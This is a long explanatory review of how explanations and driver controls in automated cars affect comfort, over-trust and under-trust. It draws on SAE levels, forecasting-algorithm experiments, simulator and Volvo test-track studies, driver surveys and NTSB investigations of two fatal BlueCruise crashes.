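# Explanations and human control in automated driving: comfort, over-trust and under-trust

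## Who drives, who watches, and what calibrated trust means

In automated driving, sensors and software do some or all of the steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road for anything that calls for a response. Many cars do part of this work while a driver supervises, and in some places taxis already carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. A screen or voice can tell people that the car is braking or that a cyclist is ahead, and a pedal, wheel or button lets them change what the car does. Designers hope that these explanations and controls will put people at ease, and that people will leave the driving to the car when it drives well and step in when it does not. But people could feel at ease without judging correctly when to step in.

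### What the person has to do

Most writing on the subject classifies automated driving by the levels in *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The levels depend on who does the moment-to-moment driving, which doesn't include choosing the destination, and on who responds when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions its maker designed it for.

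| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or brakes for a moment in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the car, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Drives, under set conditions | Stay ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Drives and, if need be, brings itself to a safe stop, under set conditions | Nothing |
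| 5 | The same, wherever a typical human driver could manage | Nothing |

People most often misunderstand the step from Level 2 to Level 3. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE International's public chart of the levels, states that a person using a Level 2 system is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The driver has to keep watching because a Level 2 system fails to recognise some events and so cannot warn the driver about them. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, gave the example of General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise. It did not guarantee a warning whenever something went wrong, so its driver had to keep looking out for hazards such as an object falling off the truck in front.

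At Level 3 the person may look away, but has to respond to a take-over request, the signal that a human must resume driving. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without listening for it. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Wendling said the car must first handle everything urgent by itself, because it makes no sense to hand an emergency to somebody who was not watching. The person is still responsible for noticing an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre. At Level 4 the person has neither duty. If the motorway ends while the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car stops somewhere safe on its own.

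These roles describe what the designer intends, which may differ from what people do. Someone who dozes off in a Level 3 car still has the job of taking over. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one vehicle might offer Level 2 on the highway, Level 3 in traffic jams and Level 4 for parking, and its owner might go from supervisor to passenger and back in a single trip. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, studied drivers on the road in a car with several levels and found some confusion about the current mode. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between the clarity that the levels offer and what users, manufacturers and policymakers understand by them, but they add that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

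A supervisor and a passenger need different things from a message or a button. The supervisor has to find out, often within a second or two, that the car has misread the road, and then needs a control that works at once. Under the standard, cars at Levels 1 to 3 hand over the driving immediately when the person asks for it. A passenger doesn't have to catch the car's mistakes, so messages are useful for knowing what the car is about to do or making sense of a strange manoeuvre. According to Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, researchers' concerns about passenger comfort have centred on the loss of control and predictability. A Level 4 car may also make the passenger wait for control. If it is travelling at speed in a tightly packed convoy, it can leave the convoy before handing over, since a human might not be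 able to drive safely there. Some Level 4 cars have no steering wheel, and the passenger's button is then more like a request to stop than a brake pedal.

### Kinds of explanation and kinds of control

A "how" explanation describes what the car is doing, such as "the car is braking". A "why" explanation gives the reason, such as "obstacle ahead". An uncertainty display shows the car's estimate of how reliable its perception or plan is, for instance with a bar that shrinks as fog thickens.

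Explanations differ in what they let a person check. Someone who already feels the car slowing down learns little from the message "the car is braking", though it would have helped a moment earlier. A why explanation can expose a mistake, because a driver who hears "obstacle ahead" and sees an empty road knows that the car is wrong. But it can only report what the car has detected. If the car misses a pedestrian, the driver gets no message about one, just as on an empty street. An uncertainty display might warn the driver in such cases, provided the car's confidence falls in the situations where it makes mistakes.

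SAE International advises against using the word "control" without qualification, because lawyers, engineers and the public mean different things by it. Kinds of control differ in how much of the driving a person can change. With a full override, the person takes over the steering and pedals from the automation. With a stop request, the person asks the car to pull over or halt, and the car determines how. A choice of manoeuvre or driving style falls between the two. The passenger might tell the car to overtake a tractor or stay behind it, or to brake more gently, while the car still does all the steering.

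Under traded control, the human and the automation take turns driving, switching, for example, after a take-over request or an override. Under shared control, both act on the steering or pedals at the same time. For example, the driver might feel the wheel push gently towards the centre of the lane, and could follow the push or resist it.

All of these are interventions, meaning acts by which a person changes what the automated car does. Perceived control is the feeling of being able to change the outcome, whether or not one can. A stop button that wasn't connected to anything could provide this feeling until someone pressed it and the car didn't stop. The feeling still matters, and Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that any account of trust should include it. Their account combines the expectation that the system will drive with the expectation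 that the driver can take over again if necessary, and it includes how well people think they would cope if the automation failed.

### Comfort, trust and reliance

Comfort is how much at ease a person reports feeling in the car. Peng and colleagues use a definition that includes "subjective feelings of ease and pleasantness", and they divide comfort into a physical part (vibration, noise, seats, the pull of a sharp bend) and a psychological part, to which trust contributes. Passengers can have one without the other. The team interviewed 27 people aged over 60 after a ride around Delft in a van that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden driver, and found psychological comfort together with physical discomfort. They also criticise studies for using comfort, trust and the feeling of safety interchangeably, often without defining any of them. That makes it hard to know what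 a high score on such a study's questionnaire measures.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the usual starting point for defining trust. It describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. In driving, trust is the belief that the car will handle a situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour that an observer can see, namely whether the person leaves the driving to the car.

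A driver can feel comfortable in an automated car and rely on it completely while trusting it very little. Suppose she is on a motorway at night in a Level 2 car, and the ride is smooth and she feels at ease. Roadworks ahead have moved the lanes, and new yellow lines cross the old white ones. She has read that the system sometimes follows the wrong lines, and if asked, she would say she doubts it can cope here. But she is feeling around in the door pocket for a toll card, and her hands stay off the wheel. Researchers who asked only about her comfort would miss the danger, and if they asked only about her trust, they would wrongly expect her to steer.

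Lee and See's account allows for cases like hers. In it, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, confidence in one's own skill and lack of time also matter. So a study of whether people rely on a car at the right moments has to record what they do at those moments.

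### Calibrated trust

People can trust automation too much as well as too little, so the goal should not be as much trust as possible. Lee and See begin with examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

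Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See plot capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, with calibrated trust along the diagonal. Over-trust lies above the diagonal, where trust exceeds capability and failures go uncorrected. Distrust, which many driving researchers call under-trust, lies below it. There, the person trusts the car less than its ability warrants, and so refuses to use it or interferes unnecessarily.

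They add two terms that matter for cars. Resolution is how precisely a driver's trust reflects differences in the car's capability. It is poor when a large change in what the car can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver with high functional specificity might trust the car to stay in its lane but not to detect a stationary fire engine. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes with the car's ability from one minute to the next.

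A driver's trust can match a car's ability on average and still be wrong in particular situations. Suppose a car drives almost perfectly in clear weather and badly in fog, and its owner trusts it moderately in both. Over a year, her trust may equal the car's average ability, but it is too low in clear weather and too high in fog. Calibrated trust in automated driving therefore has to rise and fall with what the car can do in the situation at hand, which is also the target that Walker and colleagues set. They regret that some researchers still aim for maximum trust, whatever the technology.

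Over-trust is also different from a trusting temperament. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. One possible explanation, which they think needs more study, is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

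Walker and colleagues argue that experience calibrates drivers' trust through the variety of situations they have met, not the kilometres they have driven. They describe a study in which 15 people read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Uneventful driving had taught them that the system worked, but it had also led them to forget possible limitations they had not encountered on the road.

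The other answer is information, and Lee and See distinguish three kinds: what the automation does and how reliably (its performance), how it works (its process) and why it was built (its purpose). Their "how" and "why" concern the system in general, whereas a how or why explanation in a car concerns a single action. They also warn that making information available does not by itself produce appropriate trust, since people form trust through feeling and analogy as well as analysis. Accurate messages on a screen may therefore leave a driver's trust unchanged.

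### When the car is right and when it is wrong

A person either relies on the car or does not, and the car is either right or wrong, which makes four possible cases. The car counts as right if its next action would turn out safely without help.

For most of a good trip, the car should be right and the person should leave it alone. When the car is wrong, the person may intervene, which is the reason for having a supervisor, though the intervention has to be correct and come in time. The person may also fail to act, whether because of over-trust, distraction, or a failure too sudden for anyone to catch. Finally, the person may intervene when the car is right. This is sometimes harmless caution, but Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* that a driver who overrides a Level 3 car without a request could create a new risk.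 They simulated a car pulling out around a parked vehicle on a two-lane street with oncoming traffic, where a driver who grabs the wheel halfway through may well be worse off than one who lets the car finish.

The number of interventions alone doesn't show whether people stepped in when they needed to. If a button doubles that number, the extra interventions may be necessary, needless or a mix of both, and the balance depends heavily on how often the car errs. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know whether the car was right in each event.

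People who work on automated cars disagree about how to get drivers and passengers to correct the car when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Some would give people explanations so they know when to act, and controls so they can. Others expect a human supervisor to over-trust a car that nearly always drives well, whatever explanations and controls it provides. Still others would have the driver and the automation share the steering continuously, so that the driver never stops driving.

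## The case for giving people both explanations and control

Supporters of giving people both explanations and control point to two problems with riding in a car that drives itself. A driver braces for a bend before the car reaches it because she is about to turn the wheel, but when the car drives itself, she finds out about a bend, lane change or hard braking only as it happens. She may also have no way to change what the car is doing if she dislikes it. Explanations make the next manoeuvre predictable, and controls let her change it.

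### How each completes the other

Suppose an automated car in a narrow street starts moving towards the oncoming lane. If the driver has a brake pedal but no message, she has to guess whether the car has lost track of its lane or is going round something, so she may brake during a sensible manoeuvre or fail to brake when there is a fault. If she gets the message "passing parked van" but has no pedal, she knows the plan but can't stop the car when a motorcycle is coming and the car shows no sign of having detected it. With both the message and the pedal, she can compare the plan with the road and brake if the two don't fit.

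So the supporters expect explanations to cut down needless interventions and controls to make the car's failures correctable. They also think each is worth less without the other. A warning is of little use to someone who can't act on it, and a driver who doesn't understand the car will use an override at the wrong moments. (The message may itself be wrong, of course, which would spoil the comparison.)

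Control also benefits people who never use it. Someone who knows she can stop the car can limit how badly the ride goes, like a train passenger who can see the emergency brake handle but never touches it. On this argument, perceived control itself causes comfort. Two people could hear the same messages in the same car and feel very different because only one believes she can stop it. Walker and colleagues allow for this by counting the expectation of being able to take over again as part of trust. But control protects people only if it works in time. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in a second, so pressing a stop button one second before a collision changes little.

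People who refuse to ride in an automated car never learn what it can do, so they can't correct how much they trust it. If a button that gives them some control persuades them to get in, they can begin to learn, and explanations may help them learn faster.

### People accept an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it

The clearest numbers supporting the case for giving people control come from research outside driving. People often give up a forecasting formula once they learn that it makes mistakes, even though it consistently outperforms human forecasters. This habit is known as algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) examined whether people would keep the formula if they could change its answers.

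In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to forecast the student's percentile rank on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, and they knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5. Of the participants who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, only 32% chose the model. The figure was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

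The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people need before they will choose the model. When they could not change its forecasts, 47% chose it. That rose to 71% among people who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% among those who could adjust by up to 5, and 68% among those who could adjust by up to 2. The differences among these three groups could be due to chance. Two percentiles is very little compared with an average error of 17.5, and people with that allowance moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared much less about how much.

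A third experiment, with 818 people, looked at what happens after people have used the model for a while. In the first of two rounds, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. The first group was less satisfied. Everyone then saw how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having had control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. Another possible reason, noted in the paper, is that people who couldn't adjust the forecasts had made none of their own, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate theirs would be.

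The effect also occurs with human forecasters. In a supplementary experiment, letting people adjust another person's forecasts raised the share who chose to use them from 21% to 41%. For an algorithm's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%.

People's use of their control was less encouraging. In the second round of the third experiment, those who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.50 percentiles on average, and those who adjusted the model freely were off by 20.25. Those who could adjust it by no more than 10 were off by 17.90, and those who left it alone by 18.20, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had chosen their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if the adjusters had been good at spotting the model's bad forecasts, their error would probably have been clearly lower than the model's, so the benefit came from accepting the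 model. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the forecasts worse, but think this may be acceptable if it gets people to use the model at all.

### From test scores to traffic

Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* applies the result to cars. It argues that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people's unwillingness to use them will lead to deaths, and that the forecasting experiment suggests a way to overcome that unwillingness.

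This is plausible as an argument about acceptance. An automated car is also run by an imperfect algorithm, and someone who has seen it brake hard for a shadow may decide never to use it again. A passenger who can ask for gentler braking or a longer gap to the car in front is much like a forecaster who can adjust an algorithm's forecast by a few percentiles. The car still does nearly all the driving and can reject dangerous requests. If people care more about having some control than about how much they have, these small choices might be enough to persuade them to use the car.

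The result is much less applicable to catching the car's mistakes. The model in the experiments was usually off by a moderate amount, so a small adjustment could improve almost any forecast. A well-built car rarely makes serious mistakes, but a small adjustment won't fix them. If the car hasn't detected a pedestrian, the driver has to stop it. A rule that allowed the driver of a Level 2 car to make only slight corrections would defeat the purpose of having the driver supervise.

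The forecasters also had the same nine facts as the model and did not have to decide in traffic. A supervising driver may see a pedestrian that the car has missed. Dietvorst and colleagues write that when people have important information that the algorithm lacks, large adjustments may sometimes improve accuracy, and tight limits on adjustments may not help.

The participants also risked only a bonus, which was a few dollars at most and well under that in the online experiments. People might want much more than token control over a car that could kill them.

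### The Uppsala workshop and online study

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), a team at Uppsala University, studied explanations in *Information vs situation*. They asked people how much an automated car should show them, and then tested whether the amount shown made a difference.

The first was a design workshop in which 11 people looked at computer-generated pictures on a flip chart and imagined being the driver of an automated car. In one scenario, the car is in the middle lane of a busy highway when another car cuts in from the right, dangerously close. In the other, the car is on an empty suburban street and suddenly slows to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school appears from behind some trees. For each scene, the participants chose the highest level of automation, from 0 to 3, that they would be comfortable with. The researchers also showed them all the information the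 car would use to judge the risk, such as its speed, the surrounding objects and the traffic rules in force, and asked them to use sticky notes and drawings to design a display.

The group produced two displays. One looked like an ordinary satellite navigation screen, and the people who favoured it mostly wanted the car to communicate with them only in an emergency. The other showed everything the car was processing and what it was about to do. Its supporters wanted to be able to check at any moment how the car was interpreting the scene, and considered this crucial to trusting the car. Some participants thought the ideal display would let people adjust how much information it showed.

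A larger online study of 206 licensed drivers, two thirds of whom drove every day, compared the two displays. Participants saw still images of the same two scenarios, three scenes each, with a written narration. Half saw only the navigation map and the speed, and the other half saw the full list of data and the car's recommended action. After each scene, they answered "What do you do?" by choosing from options that ranged from checking their phone to taking over the driving. The researchers converted each answer into the level of automation the participant was granting the car. Participants also reported whether they felt relaxed or tense, and whether they found the car reliable and safe.

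The table gives the size of each statistically significant difference between the two groups. Each number is based on pairing every person who saw the full display with every person who saw the sparse one. It is the share of pairs in which the person with the full display gave the higher rating, minus the share in which the person with the sparse display did. Zero means no difference, and 1 means the person with the full display gave the higher rating in every pair.

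| Scene | Trust | Comfort | Automation granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway 1: busy traffic | none | none | none |
| Highway 2: another car cuts in | 0.20 | none | none |
| Highway 3: the car brakes hard | 0.16 | 0.11 | none |
| Suburb 1: empty street | none | none | none |
| Suburb 2: the car slows for no visible reason | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Suburb 3: the school comes into view | none | none | none |

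More information raised trust and comfort only slightly, and it led people to grant more automation in only one of six scenes. The setting mattered far more. Comfort differed between people on the highway and people in the suburb by 0.61 in the first half of the study and 0.75 in the second.

The suburban street was the only scene in which every measure changed, and the only one where the reason for the car's behaviour was hidden. People with the sparse display did not know why the car was slowing down. On the highway, anyone could see the car cutting in, so a display that reported it added little. This difference fits what supporters of explanations would predict. The effect was also useful, because the car was right to slow down and the better-informed drivers were more willing to let it.

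But the car behaved correctly in every scene. It braked in time on the highway and slowed down for a school. A fuller display that makes people trust a car that drives well might also make them trust one that drives badly, and the study couldn't test this because it had no scenes in which the car made a mistake.

In a second analysis of the study, *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Kumar and colleagues (2025) sorted people's answers into three states (letting the car drive, staying alert and taking over) and calculated how often people moved between them from one scene to the next. The amount of information made no significant difference in either scenario. In the raw figures for the moment when the other car cut in, however, people who were already alert took over less often with the full display than with the sparse one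 (33% against 52%), while people who had been letting the car drive took over more often (34% against 20%). The full display may have reassured the first group and made the second more alert, as its designers would want, but the groups were small and the pattern may be noise. Most people who took over kept driving. Of those who did so when the other car cut in, 76% were still driving in the next scene.

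A handful of participants also left comments, which appear in an earlier paper by Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), *I don't like things where I do not have control*. One accepted that the car was doing its job but added, "I would be happier that I can take over if necessary". Another felt safe in the car but still preferred to take over, so feeling comfortable did not always mean relying on the car.

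The study's main weakness as evidence that explanations and control belong together is that it varied only the information. Everyone could choose to take over in every scene, so there was no comparison group without control. Ticking "I take over the driving control from the car" is also much easier than taking over at highway speed. The journal article notes that people looking at pictures feel no motion and little stress, and may not do in traffic what they imagine they would.

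### Where the feeling of control comes from

When researchers ask people what they want from an automated car, both explanations and control come up. In ten sessions of about two hours each, 29 people discussed and sketched their requirements. They expressed a general mistrust of automated cars throughout. The researchers concluded that the car should show how reliable it is in terms its users understand, and that passengers should have some say in the journey even though the car drives itself.

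Simulator experiments suggest that information can make passengers more comfortable even when they have no control over the car. In one experiment, 50 people who had never used a highly automated car sat in the passenger seat and took the same ride three times with different displays. The pedals did nothing. On one ride, the screen showed only a speedometer. On another, the screen also continuously showed the road users the car had detected and its next manoeuvre, with a countdown. On the third, it added these details only in nine complicated situations, which made up about a quarter of the ride. The passengers squeezed a lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt.

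Discomfort peaked at junctions and wherever other road users were involved, and it was lower with either display than with the speedometer alone. Both displays also raised trust by about the same amount, so passengers got little extra from having the details on screen all the time. The car made no errors on any ride, so the added trust was deserved, but passengers never rode in a car that drove badly, so it is unclear whether they would have trusted it less.

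Schneider (2025), in *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, measured the feeling of control directly. His doctoral research used virtual reality, physical simulators and staged automation to test feedback, such as light, sound, text, augmented reality and touch, that showed first-time passengers what the car perceived and intended. In the first three of his four experiments, this feedback improved the passengers' experience and made them feel safer and more in control. The fourth experiment, on non-critical failures, showed the limits of the approach.

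Not every experiment has found a benefit. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano's *Information vs situation* cites a simulator study by Mackay and colleagues (2020) in which drivers rated the car as safe and trustworthy whatever feedback it gave them. Morra and colleagues (2019), however, found that showing people a complete picture of the surroundings made a virtual-reality ride less stressful, although it took more effort to absorb, and left them more willing to try a real automated car.

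If information alone can make passengers feel more in control, the case for combining explanations with control becomes more complicated. Supporters could welcome this, since a screen would give passengers in a car without pedals some of the benefit of control. But those passengers can also come to feel more in control while still having no power over the car. A driver with a working brake needs to know when to use it, so feeling in control is not enough.

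### From feeling in control to relying well

The argument is that explanations and controls make people feel informed and in control, and so more comfortable and more willing to use the car, and that people then leave the car alone when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. The evidence on comfort and willingness is reasonably good. Information tends to put people more at ease, at least in simulator and paper-based studies, and even a little control makes them much more willing to accept an imperfect algorithm.

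The last step does not follow from the others. A person may feel just as much in control during a ride that is about to go wrong as during one that is going well. The forecasting experiments are the only ones here in which people used their control over a system that was often wrong. In those experiments, people who could make only limited adjustments did about as well as the system alone, and people who could adjust it freely did worse.

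Proving the last step would require putting people in a car that sometimes makes mistakes and recording what they do. Nobody can correct the car without a control, so the study would need to compare people who have only a control with people who have the same control and explanations. The group with explanations should step in more often when the car makes a mistake, and early enough to help, but less often when it drives well. Both results are necessary. If explanations make people step in less often in both situations, they have only made people more trusting, and if they make people step in more often in both, they have only made people more nervous.

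## The case that a human supervisor will over-trust even with both

The driver of a Level 2 car already has much of what supporters of explanations and control ask for. She can override the car at any moment with the wheel or the brake pedal. A display shows her whether the system is on, and the owner's manual lists conditions it can't handle. Many psychologists and crash investigators think that even with this information and control, she will often fail to catch the car's mistakes, because it drives so well the rest of the time. After thousands of uneventful kilometres, she stops checking on it, or she sees a hazard and waits for the car to respond.

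### From reliability to a late response

The argument is older than automated cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made it about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. One of those jobs is to watch for the automation failing.

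People are bad at supervising automation. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She also expected operators to monitor a system poorly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Researchers call it complacency when people check automation less and less because they have seen no reason to.

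A driver may have to wait many hours for an automated system to make a mistake. In Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, Guy Mangiamele, the director of a car-testing firm, expects Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, to get something wrong after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles. At 60 mph, that is roughly 8 to 17 hours of driving. The half-hour limit may not carry over exactly, because a road is more interesting to look at than a dial in a control room, but the wait is still far longer than half an hour.

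When something goes wrong, the operator is also less able to deal with it. Physical skills fade without practice. The operator loses track of what the system is doing, and that awareness takes time to rebuild. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from her phone has a second or two to do the same. Automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the person taking over needs more skill than normal.

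Better displays do not obviously help. Bainbridge considered a screen that shows operators the values a process should have, for comparison with the actual ones. She thought operators wouldn't watch that screen either if the automation hardly ever failed. The same objection applies to a car that continuously shows what it has detected, because the driver can spot a pedestrian missing from the screen only if she is still comparing the screen with the road. Bainbridge also doubted that giving people a task would keep them attentive. Plant managers had operators write down readings at intervals, but the operators could do this without noticing what the numbers were.

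All this suggests that drivers will catch a smaller share of a car's failures as the failures become rarer. Better automation can still make driving safer overall. Suppose a car makes 100 serious mistakes over some distance and its drivers catch 90% of them, which leaves ten. If an improved car makes only ten mistakes over the same distance and complacent drivers catch 70%, three are left. But a manufacturer who assumed that drivers would still catch 90% would expect one uncaught mistake instead of three.

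### The Volvo test-track experiments

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested the argument with real cars. They worked at Volvo Cars, as did their 106 participants, none of whom developed automated driving or worked as test drivers.

Each participant sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track, behind a robot-driven car travelling at up to 70 km/h. Special software kept the XC90 in its lane and at a constant distance from the car in front almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag lay in the lane ahead. Participants could see it briefly from a bend 14 seconds before they would reach it, but the car in front then hid it until swerving around it with about three seconds to go. The researchers had told everyone to supervise the whole time and said they could steer or brake whenever they wanted.

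In the first experiment, 30 people had only short instructions, which said the car could drive itself for the whole trip but asked them to supervise it. They got no reminders to pay attention. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and the longest glance lasted 39.6 seconds. One person was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself this time, so nobody hit anything, but only one of the 30 had started steering before it braked.

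The other two experiments added information and reminders, and the car no longer braked for the object. In the second, 16 people read a two-page manual that stressed the limits of the sensors and the driver's responsibility. The car displayed a warning when they looked away for too long. In the third, 60 people took a half-hour course explaining that the car did not detect objects on the road, with a video showing what to do about it. Most took the course between one day and two weeks before the drive. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a warning if they let go for five seconds.

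| Information and reminders | Object | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual; reminders to watch the road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Course; reminders to watch the road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Course; reminders to watch the road | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Course; reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Course; reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |

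Of the 76 people, 21 (28%) crashed. The differences between the groups could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the course or the hands-on rule prevented crashes. The reminders did make people watch the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, people with reminders looked at the road ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Seven of the nine people who crashed under the hands-on rule had their hands on the wheel in the last 15 seconds.

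Most of the people who crashed had expected the car to act. One in the second experiment was about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". In the third, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.24 on average, compared with 3.84 for those who didn't crash. Several said they trusted it because it had driven well up to then. Half an hour of good driving seems to have influenced them more than a course that had told them about this kind of obstacle.

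Even a visible mistake by the car didn't make every driver watchful. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six of the 16 drivers let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

Victor and colleagues conclude that people can watch the road, hold the wheel and still crash because they wrongly predict what the car will do. That is probably right for many of their drivers, though inattention also played a part. In the last five seconds of the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed glanced away from the road, compared with 7% of those who didn't. People also rated their trust after the event, when those who had just let the car hit something had a reason to say they trusted it.

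The test track may have made people passive too. There was no other traffic, two members of the research team rode along, and the inflatable car didn't look real. Some participants said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Nobody drove the same route manually, so it is unclear how many of the 21 would have hit a bag that appeared three seconds ahead in an ordinary car.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had 48 people drive through a town in a University of Leeds simulator, by day and at night, both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system. Pedestrians walked towards the road and oncoming cars prepared to turn across it. Most people reacted before the situation became dangerous when driving manually, but tended to react only afterwards with the automation on.

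The researchers had told these drivers that the system could not detect any hazard, so they had no reason to expect it to brake. Something other than misplaced trust must have delayed them. Drivers who aren't steering may be slower to start responding. Or these drivers may have delayed because the researchers had also asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible.

Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier 40-minute simulator study in which people pressed a button when they noticed a hazard. Overall, people did about equally well with and without Level 2 automation, but their performance declined faster with the automation, as research on vigilance would predict.

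### What drivers say about themselves

Surveys can reach many more people than test-track studies, but they record what people say about their driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. According to its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Users of all three said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

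Another survey answer is closer to behaviour than drivers' stated comfort with treating their cars as self-driving. Autopilot and Super Cruise can both lock drivers out if they ignore warnings to pay attention, and Fierce Sensors' *Many US drivers treat their partially automated cars as fully self-driving* reports that 40% of their users said the system had switched off during a drive and not come back on. Some of those drivers may have been paying attention, because the sensors make mistakes. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers complained of warnings to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there.

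Newer surveys suggest the same. *Allt fler missbrukar bilens säkerhetssystem*, an article from the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, describes a survey of 2,032 participants by the insurer AXA in Germany. 44% said that relying on assistance systems makes drivers less attentive. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 24, and 63% of young men, said they had used the systems to free themselves for something else, such as eating or scrolling on a phone. About a third of all participants said the systems had helped them avoid a dangerous situation. Many of these systems provide less than Level 2 automation, so the results apply more to driver assistance in general.

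Specialists are worried too, though their opinions are weaker evidence. The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety* reports a July 2026 survey of more than 1,000 people who work in transport in ten countries. 30% chose misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of road safety problems, and two thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems could do. Brembo, an Italian brake manufacturer, paid for the survey.

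### Two BlueCruise crashes

Crash investigators can often establish what the car and the driver did in the last seconds, which no survey can. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents in the United States and makes recommendations but doesn't regulate cars. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. Three people in the stationary vehicles died.

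In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen, probably at the navigation, and only glanced at the road. The NTSB attributed this distraction to overreliance on the automation. The Philadelphia driver had drunk alcohol, had probably been using her phone, and was going 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB also cited overreliance in that crash, but as one of several factors. A drunk driver might have hit the cars even without automation. Newsday reported that, as of March 2026, she was awaiting trial for homicide while driving under the influence.

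The drivers also lacked important information, because the owner's manual didn't say that above 65 mph, the part of BlueCruise that controls speed doesn't slow down for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to stop the car from braking for signs and bridges misidentified as vehicles. The manual warned only in general terms that the system was not there to prevent crashes. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect the separate emergency braking to react reliably in such conditions. Drivers who had often felt BlueCruise slow down for the car in front could easily have expected it to brake here too.

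In both crashes, a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stationary vehicle, much as the lead car did on Volvo's track. Unlike the San Antonio driver, the Volvo drivers were looking at the road most of the time.

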